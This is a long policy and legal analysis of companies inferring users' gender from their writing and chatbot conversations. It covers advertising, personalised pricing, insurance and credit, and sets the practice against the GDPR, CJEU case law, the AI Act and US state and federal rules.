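People tell chatbots things they might not post on Facebook, and companies have started to use these conversations for advertising. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would choose advertisements based partly on what people said to its assistant, Meta AI. It said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. This list is close to the GDPR's list of special categories, and like that list it does not include gender.

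When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that advertisers would not see users' conversations, that users could turn off personalisation, and that advertisements would not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. It also said it would not show advertisements to users it knew or predicted to be under 18. These commitments don't rule out using a guess about a user's gender to choose advertisements.

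Excluding a topic is also different from excluding a trait, because a model can infer a trait from a conversation about something else. Monteiro and colleagues give the example of a woman who asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager about sick leave. The topic is an email, but the model can infer something about her health. It could similarly infer her gender from a question about clothes or a mention of her husband.

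A chatbot can often choose a relevant advertisement from the user's question alone, without guessing the user's gender. The risk is greater when the company uses a profile built from months of conversations, because a wrong guess in one conversation could influence advertisements about unrelated subjects. People in Monteiro and colleagues' study were also less comfortable with this use.

### When relevance is a good enough reason

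Targeting is useful to advertisers and often harmless to users. A small company that makes beard oil would waste most of its budget if it had to advertise equally to women and men, and few women would want to see more of its ads. Citing earlier research, Corpus and Koenecke note that if women and men differ in how often they respond, equal delivery makes advertising less effective even when the predictions are perfect.

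This argument is much weaker for jobs, housing and credit. A woman who doesn't see an advertisement for beard oil loses almost nothing, but one who doesn't see a vacancy may lose the chance to apply. If an audience is half women and half men, and 90% of the views go to men, a man is on average shown the vacancy nine times as often as a woman. Women who want to work in forestry are then shown few forestry vacancies because other women seem less interested, and they can't complain about advertisements they never saw.

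How much this harms them is uncertain because the audits counted ad views, not applications or hires, and people can also find vacancies on job sites or through friends. The evidence of gender skew is much stronger for job ads than for housing ads, where Ali and colleagues found little, or for credit ads, which none of these audits tested for gender skew.

Correcting the skew can also mean that fewer people see an ad. In four of the six tests that Imana and colleagues ran with the hair product, Meta's system reduced the number of people reached in both groups they compared. An employer with a fixed budget could therefore reach fewer men without reaching any more women. Still, the average reduction of about 10% seems acceptable in exchange for fairer access to jobs, if the system does correct the skew.

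Unequal delivery of advertisements may also be avoidable. Imana and colleagues found that dividing the budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. But employers may not be able to do this. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for women and men to make sure that women saw a job advertisement, but the platform rejected the campaigns because US law forbids aiming a job advertisement at one gender.

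Platforms are better placed to balance ad delivery, since they run the auction and can see the results for every group. They can do this without guessing users' gender from their writing. Meta already measures the balance using only the gender users report, so it can't check whether people who keep their gender private are missing out.

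## Inferred gender in prices, insurance and credit

A company that can show women and men different advertisements could also charge them different prices. A guess about gender adds something different when the company is setting a price, calculating an insurance premium or deciding whether to lend.

A personalized price depends on how much the seller thinks a particular customer will pay. If women tend to pay more for a product, inferring that a customer is a woman raises that estimate, although the customer costs no more to serve. An insurance premium usually depends on the likely cost of the customer's claims. Young men have more serious car accidents than young women on average, so gender changes the expected cost. Inferred gender might also affect whether someone is eligible for a product at all. A lender might use it to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, then use that prediction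 to accept or refuse the application and to set the interest rate.

Guessing a customer's gender adds less when the company already has better information, such as a driver's mileage and past claims. Insurers can also usually ask customers their sex, so they would be most tempted to guess it where the law forbids them to use the answer.

### A price that depends on the guess

Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 women and 500 men buy the same product from an online shop. The shop runs a classifier on their reviews and messages, and it is right about 90% of each group. Customers labelled "female" pay $12 and the rest pay $10. As a result, 450 women and 50 men pay the higher price. Women pay $11.80 on average and men pay $10.20:

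gap = price difference × (share of women charged more − share of men charged more)

gap = $2 × (90% − 10%) = $1.60

Who loses depends on what the shop would otherwise have charged. If everyone would have paid $10, then 450 women and 50 men lose $2 each and no customer gains. If everyone would have paid $11, those 500 people lose $1 each, while 450 men and 50 women save $1 each. The 50 men pay more, and the 50 women pay less, only because the software misgendered them. A perfect classifier would correct both mistakes and widen the average gap between what women and men pay to the full $2.

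Deleting the label may change nothing. If the shop gives each word the same weight as before and charges $12 to everyone above the same threshold, the same 500 people pay more. Even basing prices on a single phrase can preserve much of the gap. If 60% of women and 20% of men use the phrase, and the shop charges $12 to anyone who does, 300 women and 100 men pay more. The gap is 80 cents, half of what it was.

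Using some phrases to set prices is easier to justify. A customer who writes "I need it by Friday" may be willing to pay more, whether a woman or a man. But the shop could offer faster delivery at a fixed price instead of charging according to how people describe their needs.

A 2004 EU directive bans direct and indirect sex discrimination in the sale of goods and services. The US has no general federal ban on charging women and men different prices, though California has banned the practice for services since the 1990s.

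### What companies are known to do

There is no publicly documented case of a company using gender inferred from customers' writing to set prices. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because companies keep their pricing methods secret and customers rarely see each other's prices.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating personalised pricing in 2024. It ordered eight companies to describe the pricing and customer-profiling tools they offered to other businesses. The FTC's *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025) summarises what its staff learned from six of them. These six, which included Mastercard and McKinsey, had at least 250 clients in total. Some tools recommend prices, some sort customers into groups for promotions, and others change the order in which products appear. A shop can therefore influence what people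 spend without changing any price, for example by showing new parents the expensive thermometers first.

Clients can supply a customer's gender to these tools and import data from review and customer support platforms, so a profile could contain both a customer's gender and their writing. But the staff did not report that any company had inferred gender from writing or charged people according to gender, and some of the six companies objected that their tools weren't meant to set individual prices. BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) points out that the staff paper's use cases are all hypothetical. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) accuses the outgoing Democratic majority of rushing the summaries out.

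Ferguson now chairs the FTC. Its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026) still described the extent of the practice as "not well understood". According to the law firm Wiley's *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity* (2026), by October the agency had active investigations and was preparing to demand information for a new study, probably covering delivery, ride-hailing and air travel.

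The best-known cases don't involve gender. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, describes an investigation in which the same television cost $499 or $599 in Target's app, depending on the shopper's location. Consumer Reports drew attention to price tests at the grocery delivery service Instacart, which reportedly used software from Eversight (JBizNews' *Maryland Becomes First State to Ban AI-Driven Grocery Surveillance Pricing*). Instacart said that it varied those prices at random, not according to who the customer was. If so, the tests were not personalised pricing, although customers couldn't have known that from comparing receipts.

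What people write has affected prices in at least one case. Kim reports that Uber Eats lets restaurants offer discounts based partly on the searches customers have typed. There is no sign that gender plays a part in these discounts.

In 2016 the British insurer Admiral planned to offer first-time drivers discounts based on their Facebook posts, the Guardian reported. Its software would look for signs of a careful personality, such as short, concrete sentences, and would treat frequent exclamation marks as a sign of overconfidence. Facebook blocked the plan just before launch. If women and men differ in how often they use exclamation marks, the discounts would have differed by gender too, even though Admiral wasn't trying to guess it.

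### The economists' case for personal prices

Charging people different prices can let more of them buy. Suppose the product in the earlier example costs $6 to make, and that women would pay up to $12 and men up to $8. With a single price, the shop makes a profit of $3,000 by charging $12 and selling only to women, or $2,000 by charging $8 and selling to everyone. It therefore charges $12, and the men go without. If it could set two prices, men could buy at $8 and women would pay no more than before.

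The result changes if men would pay up to $10. The most profitable single price is then $10, for a profit of $4,000. Setting two prices would cost each woman $2 and wouldn't help any customer. A regulator would therefore need to know what single price the shop would otherwise have charged, which is hard to find out once personal pricing has begun.

In theory, a monopolist that knew the most each customer would pay could take the whole benefit of every sale. The FTC notes that real companies know less and usually face competitors. It concludes from the limited research that personal prices tend to raise profits and help some customers at the expense of others, and that customers are less likely to benefit as the methods improve. In one study it cites, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used a pricing experiment at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter and found that personal prices would leave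 customers worse off in total, although more than 60% of them would pay less. In another, Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou found that customers can be worse off when only some companies can personalise prices than when all or none can.

Even a pricing scheme that helps most people can be unfair to the rest. Willingness to pay may reflect need, as in the FTC's examples of a grocer that charges a family more for milk because it has several children, and a ride-hailing company that charges more for a ride in a medical emergency. Women might also accept a higher price because they don't know men are paying less. In that case the seller profits from their ignorance, and publishing both prices would probably end the practice.

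Research cited by the FTC found that people think prices tailored to individuals are less fair than prices for broad groups. But a surcharge for women, a very broad group, would probably offend more people than one based on an individual's shopping history.

### Disclosure laws and bans

Since 2025, New York State has required sellers covered by its algorithmic pricing law to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." BCLP's *Maryland Gets Crabby with Surveillance Pricing* (2026) notes that this disclosure must be conspicuous. But a woman who reads it can't tell which data affected the price, or whether the software classified her as a woman.

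The FTC's proposal goes further. Where customers don't expect personalised prices, a seller should disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for it and the types of data used. Failing to do so would probably break the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Even this disclosure might not reveal that the seller had guessed a customer's gender. In the FTC's example of a good disclosure, the seller says that it estimated the customer's willingness to pay from previous purchases. A seller could give the same explanation if its software had also estimated the customer's gender in the process.

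The FTC says it has no power to ban personalised pricing outright, but states and cities have begun to do so. Maryland was first. Since 1 October 2026, it has barred large food shops and delivery services from using personal data to raise prices for particular people, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. The ban covers only food that is exempt from sales tax. The bill defines the banned practice as setting a price "specific to a consumer" based on that consumer's data, Customer Experience Dive reported when it passed. A shop might argue that a price for everyone labelled "female" isn't specific to anyone, though each label would come from one customer's data.

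Connecticut has also passed a law, which requires retailers to label prices that an automated system has raised using personal data, according to MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way*. Colorado's legislature passed a bill the same spring (Venable's *Maryland Leads Wave of State Surveillance Pricing Regulation*, 2026), and New Jersey's legislature sent a ban to the governor in July (PYMNTS's *New Jersey Lawmakers Send Surveillance Pricing Ban to Governor*, 2026).

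New York lawmakers passed a broader ban in June, the One Fair Price Act, which would stop companies in many industries from setting prices with data that could be traced to a person or device (Godoy, 2026, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*). The governor had not signed it by 1 December, when the state's Business Council was still asking for a veto (Bolt, 2026, *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*). New York City's council passed its own ban in November, with fines of up to $1,000 per transaction. Seattle's council has approved a narrower ban for large grocery chains, due to start in September 2027.

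Unlike discrimination law, these bans would spare customers from having to prove that the words affecting a price were a proxy for gender, because using any personal data to set the price could be illegal.

Shops could use discounts to get around these laws. The shop in the example could set a price of $12 for everyone and send a $2 coupon to customers labelled "male", who would pay what they paid before. Maryland's law allows discounts, and New York's bill would allow loyalty programmes and discounts for groups such as teachers and pensioners. Lawmakers have a reason to protect these. Uber told Kim that the city's ban would make it harder for small restaurants to reach customers, though the council's speaker said it wouldn't affect discounts. A law could rule out the shop's coupon but keep ordinary discounts by allowing only those that anyone in an openly described group can claim.

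### Insurance after *Test-Achats*

Insurers have a stronger argument for using gender, because it can predict what a customer will cost. Suppose a car insurer covers 500 women, whose claims average $400 a year, and 500 men, whose claims average $600. A premium of $500 for everyone would cover all the claims, but each woman would pay $100 more than the average woman claims. If half the women leave, the average cost of the remaining customers rises to $533, so the insurer has to raise the premium and may lose still more women. Economists call this adverse selection. The risk is smaller when the law requires people to have insurance, as it usually does for drivers, and forbids all insurers from using gender.

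If the insurer guessed gender with the 90% classifier, the claims of customers labelled "female" would average $420 and those of customers labelled "male" $580. Premiums set at those averages would be accurate for each labelled group, but the 50 women mislabelled "male" would pay $580, which is $180 more than the average woman's claims.

Premiums can be unfair even when the inferred gender is correct. A careful young man pays more because other young men crash more often. An insurer could instead base his premium on his mileage or driving record, which he has more control over. Charging men and women the same rates helps young men buying car insurance, but it helps women buying annuities. An annuity pays an income until death, and women live longer on average, so they receive more for the same price.

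The EU's 2004 directive banned insurers from using sex to calculate premiums and benefits, but it let member states keep an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged the exception, and the Court of Justice struck it down in *Test-Achats* (2011) because it had no end date, which contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment. Insurers have had to apply the same rates to women and men in new contracts since 21 December 2012.

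The court didn't reject the statistics, and it didn't decide whether insurers could use factors that correlate with sex. In later guidance, the European Commission said that they could if the factors were risk factors in their own right. For example, an insurer may charge more for a car with a powerful engine even if more men than women drive such cars.

Guessing a customer's sex from text and using the guess to set the premium would almost certainly break the rule. Admiral's exclamation marks are a harder case. As with words in job applications, the answer depends on whether they still predict risk among women and among men separately. If they do, they resemble the powerful engine; otherwise, using them is a disguised way of charging by sex.

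The US has no equivalent rule covering all insurance. Federal law stops health insurers from charging women more for individual policies, but most states still let car insurers use gender to set prices.

### Sex discrimination in US credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred US lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress later added race, age and other grounds. The act covers interest rates and other terms as well as refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, lenders generally can't ask for an applicant's sex unless the loan is for a home. A lender that guessed an applicant's sex from their emails and used the guess in a lending decision would be discriminating just as if it had asked.

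Lenders, like insurers, can argue that if they can't tell safe borrowers from risky ones, they may charge everyone more or lend less. But a borrower's record can reflect how lenders treated people in the past. A woman whose household's loans were in her husband's name may look riskier because she has little credit history of her own. The lender could check her payment records to see whether she had been paying those loans, but couldn't learn this from a guess that she is a woman.

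The law is less settled when a lender uses words that correlate with gender. Regulation B used to recognise disparate impact, so a neutral lending rule could be illegal because of its effects. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from the regulation in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), the agency will no longer use the statistical analyses that reveal such effects. The rule also makes it harder to claim that a lender discouraged people from applying because of their gender or race.

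The rule does not change the act itself, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading. In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), the second such suit (Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). A lender that deliberately chose words to exclude women would still break the law, but applicants would have to prove its intent.

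Borrowers have one advantage over shoppers. If a lender refuses them or charges them more because of a credit report, federal law requires the lender to tell them and explain the specific basis, according to the FTC. They can then challenge an error in the report. The explanation is less useful if a model used the wording of their messages, since few people could tell from a list of phrases that the model was responding to their gender.

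States can also keep stricter rules. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule that applies to mortgage lenders, and in September the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down. The lenders argue that the rule would push them to consider race, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

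## Inferred gender under data protection law

Data protection law applies when a company collects someone's writing, runs a classifier on it or stores the result, even if nobody loses money or a job. It therefore applies earlier than discrimination law, which applies when a company treats someone worse than others. In the EU, the data protection law is the GDPR.

The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it probably doesn't cover someone who privately asks a chatbot to profile a new acquaintance. Publishing the profile would probably not be exempt. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a website.

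### Whether a guess is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A gender label on a user's account seems to fit, but Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the status of inferred data was still unclear.

The doubt about whether inferences are personal data goes back to *YS* (2014), in which applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see an official's internal analysis of their cases. The Court of Justice held that the facts about them in the document were personal data but the legal analysis was not. A company could similarly argue that its conclusions about a user are analysis rather than personal data.

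Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, faced a similar argument when he asked for his marked script from an exam he had failed. According to EU Law Radar, the Irish Data Protection Commissioner refused to help, partly because of the distinction between facts and legal analysis in the *YS* case. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice (CJEU) sided with him. It explained that "any information" includes opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The examiner's comments were therefore Nowak's personal data.

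A gender label resembles an examiner's comment more than a legal analysis, because it is about the user, it affects what the user sees, and the user can tell whether it is right. A false label should also count as personal data, because the GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, and that right would be pointless if inaccurate data were not personal data.

The finding that women use a certain word more often than men is not personal data, because it isn't about any particular person. A chatbot's internal estimate of a user's gender is harder to classify. It concerns one user, but it may exist only as numbers that nobody reads and the company never stores. Even if it is personal data, the company would struggle to give the user a copy.

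Data protection law may still cover people who write under a pseudonym, since the platform may have an email address that identifies them. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court confirmed that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another that has no realistic way of identifying anyone. A researcher who receives only word counts might therefore hold no personal data, while one who receives whole posts could often find the author by pasting a sentence into a search engine.

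### When a gender label becomes sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Special category data covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Gender isn't on the list, so the label "female" gets only the GDPR's ordinary protection. But a company can infer a listed trait from data that looks harmless.

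The leading case is *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually known as *OT*. Lithuania required the head of a publicly funded body to file a declaration of private interests, which would be published online and had to name any spouse or partner. Readers could infer sexual orientation from the partner's name through what the law firm Wiggin describes as "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The court therefore held that publishing the name was processing special category data, even though the name did not explicitly reveal anyone's sexual orientation.

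The same deduction works with a gender classifier. If a forum member mentions his husband and the software labels him "male", the forum now has a record that he is probably gay or bisexual. If it labels him "female", the record falsely suggests a woman married to a man, but the court made clear in *Meta Platforms* (2023) that the legal protection applies whether or not the information is correct.

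The case began when Germany's competition authority stopped Facebook from combining users' accounts with data about their visits to other websites and apps, which could include gay dating sites and political parties' pages. The court held that Article 9 applies if the combined data reveals a listed trait, whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A platform therefore can't avoid Article 9 by pointing out that its classifier is wrong about most of the people it labels "gay", which can happen even with a fairly accurate classifier because most users are straight.

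The inference does not have to be certain either. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon that did not require a prescription. The court held that customers' orders were health data, even though some customers might have been buying for someone else, because a certain degree of probability that the medicine was for the customer was enough.

Under these rulings, a platform that stores gender labels alongside years of posts about husbands and wives arguably holds special category data about most of its married users, including the straight ones. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis, in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, warns that deleting sensitive fields may not be enough, because companies also have to look for proxies and inferences. The court has not yet set a limit, and if it applied its reasoning to everything from which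 someone could deduce a listed trait, almost any large collection of text would need explicit consent or another exception.

One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public". According to *Meta Platforms*, this requires a clear and deliberate choice to show the information to everyone, so a post that only hints at a trait shouldn't qualify. Rumbold and Wilson take a similar view, that nobody can waive privacy by accident. Even an open statement has limited effect. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned at a public event that he was gay, but in *Schrems* (2024) the court held that this didn't entitle Facebook to use other data about his sexual orientation for advertising.

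### Transgender status

Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection to data about health and sexual orientation, but it doesn't mention gender identity. A post about hormone treatment contains health data, and a label derived from it would too. However, many transgender people have no medical treatment, and being transgender is neither an illness nor a sexual orientation. An inference that someone is transgender may therefore receive weaker protection than an inference that they have a minor health condition such as hay fever.

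A court could close this gap by reading "health" or "sex life" broadly, but that would mean treating transgender people as patients or misdescribing what the inference is about. The GDPR's rules for all personal data may be more useful. Suppose a classifier labels a woman's posts male up to 2019 and female from 2020. Companies may keep personal data only for as long as they need it, and a company would have trouble explaining why it still needs the first label. Deleting that label would remove most of the evidence that her label changed, whether or not that evidence was special category data.

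### Legal grounds for guessing

A company also needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using ordinary personal data. If it doesn't have consent, it will usually claim that inferring gender is necessary for a contract with the user or for its own legitimate interests.

*Mousse* (2025) makes both claims harder to defend. SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". Mousse, an association that opposes discrimination against LGBT people, complained that the company didn't need this information. SNCF Connect replied that it used the titles to address customers politely. The Court of Justice held that a railway can carry passengers without knowing their titles and can greet them in neutral terms. If gender matters for a particular service, such as a sleeping compartment reserved for women, the company can ask the passengers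 concerned.

The company can't rely on legitimate interests if it didn't tell customers what the interest was, if it collected more data than it strictly needed, or if customers' rights outweigh the interest. On the last point, the court mentioned the risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

If a railway doesn't need to ask for a customer's gender to be polite, it doesn't need to infer that gender either. Similarly, a French chatbot could rephrase a sentence to avoid choosing between *prêt* and *prête*. Companies with a more specific reason for inferring gender have a better case, particularly if nothing less intrusive would work.

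Advertising is the most common reason for inferring gender. Under the GDPR's preamble, direct marketing may be a legitimate interest, but in *Meta Platforms* the court held that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to personalise advertisements without their consent. Facebook also couldn't claim that such advertising was necessary for its contract with users unless it couldn't provide the service without it. A platform that infers gender from posts to sell advertisements therefore probably needs users' consent.

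### What users can find out

The GDPR requires companies to tell people how they use their data. If a company got the data from someone other than the person concerned, its notice must also list the categories of data. In *Másdi* (2024), a case about Hungarian Covid certificates, the Court of Justice applied the same rule to data that an organisation generates itself. On that reasoning, a platform that infers gender should list "inferred gender" in its privacy notice, and "information about your activity" wouldn't be enough.

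The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommendations. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out that the largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling. Users who choose it can stop a gender guess from affecting the order of their feed, though the platform may still keep the guess.

People can also ask for a copy of the data a company holds about them, which should include any inferred label. They generally can't see other people's data, so they can't check the comparisons behind the guess. If software makes an important decision about them, they are entitled to meaningful information about its logic. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation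 of how the software had used the data, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

Access requests can produce evidence. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) describes drivers using them to find out how the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola matched, priced and rated their work. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ordered both companies to disclose personal data and information about some of their automated decisions.

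### Correcting the guess or objecting to it

*Deldits* (2025) is the main ruling on correcting a gender record. Hungary granted asylum to an Iranian transgender man based on medical certificates that described him as male, but registered him as female. The authorities refused to correct the record because he hadn't proved that he had undergone surgery. The Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on why an organisation recorded the information. If the register was meant to identify him, the relevant gender was the one he lived in, not the one assigned at birth. The authorities could ask for reasonable evidence but not require surgery.

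A company might reply that its label accurately records what its software estimated. *Nowak* gives this argument some support. The court said that candidates can't use the right of correction to improve their exam answers, because a wrong answer is an accurate record of what they knew on the day. A company could perhaps keep old outputs for testing on that basis. But once it uses the label as the user's gender when choosing advertisements or ranking posts, the purpose is to know the user's gender, and a wrong label is inaccurate.

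For a user who is uncomfortable with a gender label in an advertising profile, objecting to the profiling is usually better than correcting the label, because correcting it means telling the company their gender. People have an absolute right to object to direct marketing, including the profiling behind it, and they don't have to say whether the guess was right. If the company uses the label for other purposes on the basis of legitimate interests, people who object must give reasons that relate to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

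Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. Showing someone an advertisement for shoes rarely has such an effect, but rejecting a job application does. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might apply to a firm that scores covering letters for employers.

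Human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has real influence over it. Four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for suspected fraud. Turki reports that in three of the cases, the court found that Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had the information and authority to change the result.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Most of these rules concern what a company does with data, not whether its conclusions are justified. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose a new right to fill this gap. It would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain:

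- why it is acceptable to draw the inference from this kind of data;
- why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and acceptable for it;
- how accurate and statistically reliable the data and methods are.

People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

Suppose an employer estimated applicants' gender from their letters and used it to score them. A very accurate classifier might meet the third requirement, but the practice would fail the second, because gender doesn't show who can do the job. The proposal would do less about X's gender labels, which users can easily verify and which mostly affect advertisements. Wachter and Mittelstadt's right might not cover these labels at all unless the guess exposed something a user wanted to hide.

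Critics can reply that "acceptable" is too vague a standard. A regulator would have to decide which conclusions companies may draw about people, and reasonable people disagree even about simple cases such as film recommendations. Explaining a method could also reveal trade secrets. And a duty to be accurate may encourage companies to collect more data, which would expose more people who want to keep their gender private.

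The purpose of data protection law is also disputed. In *YS*, the Court of Justice refused to use it to check officials' legal reasoning. On this view, employment law should deal with bad hiring decisions and credit law with bad lending. Wachter and Mittelstadt criticise this narrow view because many harmful inferences fall outside any such specialised law.

Court rulings have since achieved part of the proposal's aim. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* strengthens the right to an explanation, and *Mousse* makes companies justify their need for gender data. But neither ruling gives people a general right to make a company show that its conclusions about them are sound, so the proposal would still add something.

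### The AI Act and writing style

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't mention gender, so it doesn't cover a camera that labels passers-by "female" or "male".

The European Parliament's 2023 version of the ban would have covered "sensitive or protected" characteristics generally, including gender. The final text replaced that phrase with a fixed list close to the one in Article 9 of the GDPR. The act does treat biometric categorisation by protected characteristics as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight once those rules apply. Users of biometric categorisation systems must also generally inform the people they categorise.

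For text, it matters whether writing style counts as biometric data. The AI Act's definition covers data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR's, it doesn't require that the data allow unique identification. One could argue that a habit of phrasing is a behavioural characteristic, like a way of walking, and that counting function words is technical processing. Authorship attribution works because such habits are fairly stable.

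The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the banned practices support the opposite view. When discussing emotion recognition, they treat how a person types as biometric, but not what they write. By that reasoning, a keyboard app that guessed gender from typing rhythm would be using biometric data, while one that guessed it from emoji would not. Writing style falls between the two but is probably closer to content, because software can analyse it in a finished text without observing the writer.

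If a court counted writing style as biometric, the ban would apply to a program that inferred sexual orientation from it, but still not to one that inferred gender.

### State laws in the US

The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so people's rights depend on where they live. California's Consumer Privacy Act expressly defines inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer's characteristics or preferences.

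In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that the California Consumer Privacy Act lets consumers demand to see inferences that a business has generated about them internally, even if the business drew those inferences from public records that the act itself doesn't cover. The business doesn't have to reveal its algorithm, but it can't call an inference a trade secret without showing why.

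The condition about creating a profile limits what a business must disclose. A shop that stores "probably female" in a customer's file must disclose it on request, but a chatbot that estimates a user's gender to choose one word, and keeps no record, probably hasn't created a profile. The right to delete is narrower than the right to know. It covers only information the business collected from the consumer, and a company can argue that it produced the inference itself.

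California law gives stronger protection to a list of sensitive personal information that includes health and sexual orientation. Gender isn't on the list, but the contents of private messages are, unless the business was the intended recipient. Consumers can limit the use of sensitive information when a business uses it to infer characteristics about them. A platform that ran a gender classifier on messages between two users would therefore face restrictions that a chatbot company running one on its users' prompts might avoid.

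Other states define sensitive data differently:

| Inferred trait | GDPR Article 9 | California | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman or man | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Transgender or non-binary | Not listed; may reveal health | Not listed | Not listed | Sensitive |
| Sexual orientation | Special category | Sensitive | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| Health | Special category | Sensitive | Sensitive if it reveals a diagnosis | Sensitive |

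Delaware, New Jersey and Maryland also list transgender or non-binary status as sensitive data. Oregon requires companies to get consent before using sensitive data, and Maryland forbids selling it. These laws settle the case that the GDPR leaves open. However, a classifier that can only output "female" or "male" may not need consent, even though it always misgenders non-binary users, while adding a "non-binary" label would make it produce sensitive data.

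Some state laws mention inferences explicitly. Colorado's privacy rules regulate "sensitive data inferences" and generally require consent for them. Washington's 2023 health privacy law covers health information that a company derives from other data by machine learning. But most state laws exclude information that people have made public. A company could argue that this lets it use public posts freely, and states without an opinion like Bonta's have less guidance on whether the exclusion also covers inferences from those posts.

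### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change the GDPR itself. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws to reduce companies' costs. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they can't start negotiations with the European Parliament until it has agreed its own. Turki reported on 17 November that Parliament was still discussing the proposal. Parliament had already approved a separate omnibus on the AI Act on 16 June, according to the European Parliament Think Tank's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but that omnibus does not make these changes to the GDPR.

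The most far-reaching proposal concerns the definition of personal data. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation that has no means of identifying the people behind it. An advertising firm that received gender labels attached to random codes might then have no GDPR obligations to those people, even though the labels still affected which adverts they saw.

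Supporters say this would make the law more realistic. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the test should be whether the organisation holding the data can realistically identify someone, not whether anybody could. *EDPS v SRB* already moves the law partway towards that test. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the EU's data protection authorities objected that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council sided with them and kept the existing definition.

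The Council wants to allow some use of sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council added safeguards to the Commission's version. Depending on the final wording, the exception could make it easier to train a chatbot on posts that reveal people's health or sexual orientation. It would matter less for gender, which Article 9 doesn't protect.

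The Commission also proposed to relax the rules on automated decisions. At present, a company has trouble arguing that it needs software to make a decision if a person could make it equally well. Under the proposal, that possibility would no longer rule out the argument by itself. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early Council draft had dropped the proposed restructuring of Article 22, which contains these rules. Parliament's draft report from June also largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions and people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

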